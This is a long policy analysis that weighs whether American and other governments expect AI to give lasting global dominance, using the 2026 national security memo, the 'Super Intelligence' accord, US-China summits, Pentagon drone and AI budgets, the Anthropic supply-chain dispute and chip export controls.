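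One could reasonably read the memorandum as a bid for dominance. Officials who believed that private companies would build a decisive AI would want early access to it, protection against theft and a guarantee that the company could not switch it off, and Trump orders something like each of these. He also lets agencies develop their own systems where commercial ones won't do, and he required a classified annex within 90 days, which may go further than the public text.

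The details count against the reading that the US government expects dominance. Trump wants agencies to catch up with the public, whereas a government expecting dominance would want the best models long before the public and might never release them. His security partnerships are for "willing" companies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes another recent order on AI security, under which developers may submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release. A month's voluntary review is useful for patching software, but it is very short notice for a model that would decide the balance of power.

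The most revealing orders in Trump's memorandum concern suppliers. He wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system on which American forces depend. This demand followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government has turned to contracts for leverage because it depends on technology it "cannot replicate". Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under Biden, found "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy. If he is right, Washington moved from "a decisive edge" to "a decisive and enduring advantage" without doing much differently.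 The memorandum's orders fit the middle expectation, although its wording fits the strongest.

In his other order that week (Federal Register, 2026), Trump likewise wrote of "our global AI dominance" and then directed officials to strengthen the cyber defences of government systems.

### "Super Intelligence" and the Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of the old one (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). An official report on Super Intelligence may now be about software that sorts benefit claims. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

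Analysts who search American documents for "superintelligence" will now have the same problem that they have with the Chinese term for AGI. The new name is also poor evidence of what Trump expects, because he seems to like it for being flattering. In early December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super", and added that it might sometimes be "too super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). On the day of the order he also said that the technology would eclipse the Industrial Revolution, which is a grand version of the weakest expectation, much as Xi's "epoch-making" was.

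The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it. The signatories left room for future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027.

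The Accord may mean that officials don't think any of these companies is about to acquire the means to dominate the world, since they would hardly ask such a company to police itself. But officials who feared that China might get there first could also prefer light rules, because heavy ones might slow the companies down. Either way, the Accord leaves the companies to audit themselves, which rules out the state control that the Manhattan Project comparison implies.

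### Talking to Beijing

Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, yet he discussed AI with Xi Jinping at three summits in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides signed no agreement on guardrails at the first summit, in Beijing in May. American and Chinese officials discussed guardrails in September while Trump was rejecting them in public, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

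After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also said that Xi had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the name, which commits it to very little (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026).

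After the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke of joint guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into its definition. Given the renaming, they may have been discussing existing systems such as chatbots. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

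Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave the clearest account of what Trump and Xi had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more but is vaguer, since nobody has defined "major". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither government had explained how it would work.

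These agreements are weak evidence about what Trump expects. They don't limit the training of models or the pace of research, so a government confident of winning could sign them all. A hotline is slightly better evidence, because it may suggest that a government expects its rival to last. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, when each had accepted that the other would be around for a long time. But a government that expects to win might also want one for the dangerous years beforehand.

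After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. He seemed to assume that China would remain a capable rival. He also said that the United States did not want to break its economic ties with China.

### What officials say when they are not drafting policy

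Officials speaking informally tend to be more dramatic and less precise. In June 2026 Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that "AI has the ability to create superpowers". He compared AI to the spider that bit Peter Parker, with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, called the contest a moral race as well as an economic and military one, and said that America must not lose it.

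Mast's Spider-Man comparison doesn't necessarily imply lasting dominance, since Spider-Man's powers have never stopped new villains from appearing. Banks's claim that the country must not lose is consistent with expecting lasting dominance, but senators say the same about semiconductor plants and shipyards, so the claim doesn't show that he expects it. The event was also about export controls, which gave both men a reason to make the stakes sound as high as possible.

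The interviews by Pruet and colleagues are a better guide to what security officials think in private, but OpenAI published them, and its staff chose whom to interview and whom to quote. The paper argues for closer work between officials and AI laboratories, and proposes measuring countries by "National Inference Compute", the rate at which they can produce output from AI models. Both would be good for OpenAI's business, which includes selling AI to the government.

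Even so, the interviewees did not endorse the strongest expectation. None claimed to be able to predict the outcome or to know the best course. One thought the main obstacle to understanding AI was "a visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, worried about losing an advantage, because enemies could use AI to find American forces through patterns in their operations.

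Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, came closest to describing a decisive advantage, which he saw as economic. He thought the most important thing was to reach advanced AI first and quickly turn it into real advances. He said a country that quietly used AI to put fusion power on the grid, or to make a $500 electric car, "can own the economy of the world". He did not say how long that ownership would last.

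Pruet and colleagues explain why informed people can remain undecided. If capability rises gradually as developers spend more, a country that is behind loses little by waiting. If it jumps, a small lead might be decisive. They place "spiky" AI between these cases, meaning AI that is extraordinary in a few fields such as hacking and ordinary elsewhere. American officials have to write strategy without knowing which of the three cases they will face. That may be why their documents combine sweeping promises with cautious orders. Promising dominance does little harm if the jump never comes, and adopting good models is sensible in all three cases.

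### Britain and Europe

America's allies have little chance of coming first, and they write more about being left behind and losing control. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He has also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

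Burnham accepts the premise behind the idea of a runaway lead, that AI may soon speed up its own improvement. His warning, like the one in a *Qiushi* article two weeks earlier, was about what the machines might do to everyone. He did not say that the first country to reach the tipping point would rule the rest. His position also serves Britain's strategic interest, because a country that cannot win a race benefits from rules that bind the front-runners. Putin's complaints about monopoly had a similar motive. Britain would give up little under the compact, so it is weak evidence of how strongly Burnham holds his view.

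Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it within a year. The Commission also anticipated, in its AI Continent Action Plan, that the next generation of frontier models might be a leap towards AGI. Neither statement included a claim that Europe, or anyone else, would gain lasting power over the rest.

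*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe study by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025, reissued May 2026), says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and could alter the distribution of economic and military power. It puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the best, and Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 per cent. It concludes that, on present trends, the EU could face a choice between deep dependence on foreign AI and "relative economic and strategic marginalisation".

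Marginalisation would be milder than subjection, because Europe would still have its own governments and armies, and France its nuclear weapons. But Europe would buy its most important technology from companies it doesn't control. Negele and colleagues recommend that the Commission's president order a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. If Europe expected permanent defeat within a decade, it would probably want faster action than a report.

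Allies in Asia also act as though countries that don't come first in AI can still benefit from it. South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, which only makes sense as a goal if third place is worth having. European and Korean officials may be wrong about this, but they have more reason than most to think about it carefully, because a place behind the leader is the best they can realistically hope for.

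## What military spending and procurement show

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that had received $225.9 million the year before. DAWG had absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* put the increase at 24,070 per cent.

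The percentage exaggerates the change, because DAWG was tiny and other parts of the Pentagon were already buying drones. In their budget for fiscal 2026, officials asked for $16.5 billion, of which $3.1 billion was for weapons against drones and the other $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). For 2027, they sought about $74 billion for roughly the same things, which is four and a half times as much and still a very large increase for one year.

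DAWG accounts for $54.6 billion of the $1,500 billion defence request, or 3.6 per cent. Its share of the Pentagon's own part of the request, $1,450 billion, is 3.8 per cent. Some reports give 15 per cent, probably because they divided by the wrong total. $53.6 billion of the DAWG money was in a separate $350 billion portion of the request, and it makes up 15.3 per cent of that portion.

The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Pentagon, breaks down the $53.6 billion as follows.

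| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defending more than 250 sites against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Training people and units | 4.3 | 8% |

Only the software is close to AI research, and it gets less than a third of what the Pentagon wants for shooting down drones. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters that all the drone and counter-drone money was going into "existing systems and technologies", so none of it would pay for a frontier model.

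Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs DAWG, gave his reasons in September, saying that an enemy can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone and that "we are on the losing end of that cost imposition curve". Marks was worried that drones help poor countries hurt rich ones. He expects a military edge to matter a great deal, but a technology that helps poor countries in this way is nearly the opposite of one that gives a country lasting dominance.

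### What Congress has done with the request

The administration put nearly all of DAWG's money into reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority. Hurst said this gave the Pentagon more time to spend the money and suited one-off increases and fast-changing technologies. The choice also made the money depend on a bill that nobody had yet written.

Congress then used its next reconciliation bill for immigration enforcement. In June the House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG the $1 billion the administration had requested through the ordinary budget. By August three of the four committees that handle defence had released bills, none of which included the $350 billion (McDougal, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*). Republicans were discussing a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mostly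 to replace munitions fired in the war with Iran. In September Breaking Defense calculated that without a reconciliation bill DAWG would get less than 2 per cent of the funding originally planned (*‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, 2026).

In November, Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget. Their draft, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, includes $47.2 billion for munitions and an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion already requested, DAWG would have $4 billion, about 18 times its 2026 budget but 7 per cent of what the administration wanted. On 19 November the Pentagon was still operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that broadly keeps spending at the previous year's level.

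Both the request and the response are evidence of what Washington expects. Trump's officials wanted a great many drones quickly, but were unwilling to cut other spending in the regular budget to get them. Republican senators wanted Patriot missiles more. Neither group acted as though autonomous weapons would soon decide the contest with China. The senators also objected to the funding method as well as the amount. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they wrote that progress depends on steady annual increases and not on "one-time infusions of cash alone".

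### What Washington spends on AI itself

The same $350 billion includes a larger clue to official thinking about advanced AI, the Pentagon's request for $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres that the government owns. Officials complained that the armed forces had been buying scattered clusters of processors as the need arose. They wanted to replace these with secure data centres, regional computing centres next to military headquarters, and smaller units in containers for use in the field. They said this would "build enduring strategic advantage". The plan also includes a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon may want to train models as well as run them.

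Of all the public items in the American budget, this one best fits an expectation of lasting dominance, but it is modest next to private spending. Industry executives put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at around $50 billion, most of it for chips, so $46 billion would buy a little less than one gigawatt. Private developers are building single campuses of that size. The Pentagon wanted to spread its purchase over several years and many sites, which suits an organisation with many users better than one trying to train the world's best model.

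The rest of the AI request follows the same pattern. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, lists $6.8 billion for putting AI into military systems and workflows and $2.2 billion for AI research. The Pentagon requested about three times as much for using AI as for researching it. It also requested $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified.

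The US government has paid the frontier laboratories very little. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined ceiling of $800 million is less than half of the $1.9 billion that Senate appropriators recently added for one extra destroyer. A few weeks after the contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. The companies hoped to win a large customer, so the price is a poor measure of the models' value, but the government got frontier AI for almost nothing and didn't need to outbid anyone.

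In December 2025, the Energy Department announced about $320 million in initial funding for the Genesis Mission, the research programme that Trump likened to the Manhattan Project.

### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and private companies

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. Its spending peaked in 1944 at about $0.94 billion, when US GDP was $224 billion. Apollo spending peaked in 1966 at about $3 billion, when GDP was $815 billion. Each peak was roughly 0.4 per cent of GDP.

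Senate appropriators put their $1,072.7 billion defence bill at 3.22 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33.3 trillion. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, which would be about $133 billion a year today.

| Spending | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.94 billion | 0.42% |
| Apollo, 1966 | $3 billion | 0.37% |
| DAWG, as requested for 2027 | $54.6 billion | 0.16% |
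| DAWG, Senate draft | up to $4 billion | 0.01% |
| Pentagon AI computing, as requested | $46 billion over several years | 0.14% in total |
| Genesis Mission, first announcement | $0.32 billion | 0.001% |
| Four technology companies' planned investment, 2026 | about $650 billion | 2% |

The Pentagon's budget request does not amount to a Manhattan Project for AI, though the total is nearly large enough to suggest one. It has $58.5 billion for AI and command systems and another $54 billion for autonomous systems, a total of $112.5 billion, or 0.34 per cent of GDP. But almost half of that is for drones and other unmanned vehicles, much of the rest is spread over several years, and Congress has not funded the part of the request that contained most of the money. The Manhattan Project also had one purpose and the highest priority for scarce materials, whereas DAWG's director has warned a conference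 that he might not get "something".

Secret spending could make the total higher. Roosevelt's officials hid the Manhattan Project's money in the War Department's accounts, and very few members of Congress knew what it was for. An AI project on that scale would be harder to hide, since it would need many chips from a handful of suppliers and as much electricity as a city. But a small classified project attached to a private laboratory would not appear in these figures.

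The last row of the table is by far the largest. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $650 billion together that year, mostly in data centres and the chips inside them. Some of that money pays for ordinary cloud computing and warehouses, and some of it goes abroad. Even if only half were for AI in the United States, it would be 1 per cent of the country's GDP, more than twice the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Unlike those projects, this spending comes from private companies hoping to make a profit.

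### China's public money

China's figures are much less certain, because national ministries, provinces, cities, state banks and state-owned companies all pay for AI, and many announced sums are targets for raising money from other investors. In January 2025 state investors set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, a little over $8 billion. That March, officials announced a venture capital fund that they hoped would bring in 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. If it does, it will invest an average of 50 billion yuan a year, about 0.04 per cent of China's GDP, in AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields. The state's third fund for the chip industry, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan for 15 years.

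China's central government budgeted about 398 billion yuan for science and technology in 2025, or 0.28 per cent of GDP. That covers all the science it supports, from particle physics to crop breeding, so AI can get only part of it.

Estimates of China's government spending on AI vary widely. In 2019, researchers at CSET concluded that public spending on AI research in 2018 was probably between $2 billion and $8.4 billion, well below the tens of billions a year commonly claimed. In 2025, analysts at Bank of America put China's total investment in AI that year at 600 to 700 billion yuan, with about 400 billion coming from the government. The government's part would be 0.29 per cent of GDP, which would bring China closer to the Manhattan Project's share than the American government is. The two estimates can't be used to measure growth, because the bank counted capital spending on data centres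 and related infrastructure, while CSET counted research.

If the bank is roughly right, the Chinese state pays for well over half of China's AI investment, while the American government pays for a very small share of America's. This is partly because Chinese companies are weaker. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, while Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026 alone. The Chinese state also heavily subsidises electric cars, solar panels and shipyards without expecting them to give it power over the world. Public AI investment of this size is as consistent with that industrial policy as with a more ambitious aim.

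China's military purchases are a better guide to whether it expects a military edge from AI. In 2021 CSET researchers studied tens of thousands of the armed forces' published contracts from 2020 and estimated that they were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, under 1 per cent of the official defence budget. They were buying autonomous vehicles and tools for intelligence analysis, equipment maintenance and information warfare. The estimate excludes secret purchases, and spending has surely risen since. Still, the purchases resemble the Pentagon's, and some, such as software to predict engine failures, meet routine military needs and are not a means of dominating the United States.

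### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's treatment of one supplier may reveal more about what it expects from AI than its budget does. Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on American systems. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's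 ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

One explanation is that officials think frontier models are too important for a private company to set conditions on them. A general who expected AI to decide the next war would not want a supplier to object to a mission while the war was being fought. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove its limits on how its models are used, much as a state might treat the only factory making a vital part.

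The opposite explanation is that officials think any one supplier is replaceable. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within about a day of the break with Anthropic, and Google and xAI were also available. A buyer with several good alternatives can make an example of one seller without losing much. Anthropic's Dario Amodei complained that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security.

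The outcome favours the second explanation. Officials could have kept the model by compelling Anthropic or accepting its two conditions, but they chose to do without it. A government that believed a few months' lead in AI would determine which country dominates the others should have been very reluctant to give up the model, because it could not know which laboratory would take the lead. However, the dispute may have had little to do with the value of AI. If the Californian court was right about retaliation, the administration was punishing a company it disliked, which governments sometimes do even when it harms their own interests. The demand for unrestricted use also fits all three expectations, because armies also object to conditions on ordinary equipment such as trucks.

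### Which expectation the money fits

American military spending fits the middle expectation, that AI will give a military edge. The Pentagon wants drones, defences against drones, and computing for a large staff that will use AI every day. It labels many of these "dominance", and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says the budget as a whole will ensure "military dominance for decades to come". That budget also has $71.4 billion for nuclear forces, including new submarines that the navy expects to operate for about 40 years, so its planners don't seem to expect AI to make nuclear weapons pointless. China's military purchases also fit the middle expectation, but its civilian spending fits the weakest, that AI is a transformative technology.

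The best objection is that private money makes public money unnecessary. Roosevelt had to pay for the atomic bomb because no company would have built one for the market. Companies are now investing in AI at five times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and Trump can buy the results or, in an emergency, take control of them. He has also helped the companies outside the defence budget, for example through a 2025 tax law that lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

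Given this objection, low government spending on frontier AI is very weak evidence that the government doesn't expect dominance. But the objection doesn't explain why the government spends so little on laboratory security, which companies have less reason to fund. If Chinese spies copy a laboratory's best model, the company loses some business, but the country loses everything if the theory of lasting dominance is right. The company will therefore spend far less on security than the country should want. Protecting a handful of laboratories against the best-resourced spies would cost a small fraction of the $54.6 billion the administration wanted for drones. Washington has offered partnerships to willing companies.

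## What export controls show

Washington has been much stricter about chips than about the security of AI laboratories. Since October 2022 it has barred American companies from selling their best AI chips to China, which has cost them billions of dollars in sales. Officials have had to decide, for each chip, how much computing power to let a rival buy. Their decisions are good evidence of what they expect from AI, because a mistake in either direction has serious consequences.

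### Why chips, and which ones

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and compute. A government can do little to keep data or algorithms from a rival, since anyone can copy data, and researchers publish algorithms or take them to their next job. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that have to be shipped, and very few companies can make good ones. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. American officials can regulate most of this supply chain, because their rules also cover many foreign goods that depend on American tools or software.

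An export ban on chips takes effect slowly because chips last for years. The rival keeps the ones it has already bought and falls behind only as others move to newer generations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, scores each chip by its "total processing performance", the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. Exporting a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more to China requires a licence, which BIS for years normally refused. BIS also divides the score by the chip's area, because a buyer could otherwise get round the limit by wiring together many small chips of equal quality. Looser restrictions begin at 2,400, and Nvidia designed a chip for China,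 the H20, that scores 2,368.

BIS also restricts the machines and parts that China would need to make such chips itself. Its 2022 rules targeted factories making processors at 16 nanometres or finer, or advanced memory. The Netherlands and Japan, which make machines that China cannot easily replace, added their own controls in 2023.

### Tightening under Biden

The National Security Commission on AI had wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. On 16 September 2022, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a technology conference that a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

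A government that expected lasting dominance would want this, but Sullivan was talking about computing in general, which he grouped with biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers" for the rest of the economy. He did not mention AGI. His example of what controls could do was Russia, which had resorted to using dishwasher chips in its military equipment. That argument for weakening an enemy's army would hold even if AI never got much better than it was in 2022.

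BIS published its rules three weeks later, on 7 October. Officials justified them by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. The first version had a large loophole, because it covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them to China as the A800 and H800.

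BIS took a year to close the loophole. In October 2023 it dropped the limit on connection speed, added a limit on performance relative to chip size, and extended the ban to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia then produced the H20, which complied with the new rules. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 companies to its trade blacklist. Throughout this period, Chinese companies could legally rent the banned chips in other countries' data centres.

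Biden's last and most ambitious measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy American chips more or less freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy none. Most others had a national allowance of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, though companies that met security standards could get more. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. It came closer than any other American policy to what a government expecting lasting dominance would do, because it rationed compute even to friendly countries and treated model weights as a strategic good.

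It never came into operation. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 Trump administration officials announced that they would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Reversals under Trump

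Trump's officials were at first stricter than Biden's about Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 they told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July they changed their minds, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese sales of the chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

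On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. Its score is over three times the limit for a licence and nearly seven times the H20's. The rules that followed in January required independent testing in the United States and capped Chinese sales at half of American ones. Because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports, the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

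Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a House inquiry that the administration had first wanted 50 per cent of the revenue from chip sales to China. He proposed 15 and accepted 25, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). The Commerce Department later licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It let some in from August, and Nvidia's sales of these chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, according to Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. BigGo Finance calls the sales minimal. If an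 H200 costs between $25,000 and $35,000, they amount to 70,000 to 100,000 chips, at most about a sixth of the number licensed.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia stopped the sales altogether. Huang had briefly lost his job after reports about his personal conduct, and Congress was investigating the smuggling of Nvidia's chips. The administration had just announced a rule, which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. About 760 H200s would reach that figure, so the limit is low. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except to American companies' own facilities there.

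In its press release announcing the rule, BIS (2026) attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation, and may mean that the Commerce Department did not want the rule.

At the start of December 2026, Nvidia held licences for hundreds of thousands of chips but was not shipping them. Its newer Blackwell chips remained off limits to China. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to write the Blackwell restrictions into law for at least 18 months, so that no president can trade them away during that time.

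### Smuggling

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

Many of the senators' questions were about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS extended its ban to Chinese companies abroad, Megaspeed's owners moved it to a new Singaporean parent company, and four days later Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. McGuire, who takes these details from the *New York Times*, adds that Megaspeed had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without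 a licence. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, and McGuire complains that Huang could not or would not tell the senators how many went to Megaspeed. In 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips had reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that Washington was not watching closely. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 to enforce controls on all sensitive exports, from chips to machine parts. Officials who thought these chips would decide who ruled the world could have hired many more inspectors for the price of one warship.

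### Whether the controls slowed China

Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Kessler told Congress that June that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Some private analysts thought it would ship several times as many, partly by using parts TSMC had made for a front company. McGuire, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's output was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's, measured by total computing power, and predicted that the share would fall as Nvidia's chips improved.

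The people who train China's models mostly agree that the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of compute to research while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at under 20 per cent. Both men had an interest in making their achievements look harder, but they also had a reason to play down the shortage, because their companies were trying to attract investors.

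It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. American companies were ahead before 2022 and invest far more than Chinese ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, whose low cost shocked American investors, on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to get past the first rule. The episode therefore supports the case for tighter controls as much as the view that controls are futile. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, credits the controls with helping Anthropic and OpenAI stay ahead, and adds that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds.

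The controls have probably slowed China's AI development, mainly by limiting how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers its companies can serve. Chinese developers still make good models, which in late 2026 were some months behind the best American ones. American officials knew all this when they chose to allow sales of the H200 to China.

### The American record against the strongest expectation

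| | If Washington expected lasting dominance | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | No sales to China | Licensed nearly 580,000 H200s in return for 25% |
| Rented chips | A ban from the start | Allowed large-scale renting abroad until November 2026 |
| Chinese companies in the United States | The same ban as in China | Still lets them buy without a licence |
| Chipmaking machines | No sales to China | Kept out ASML's best; some older ones still go |
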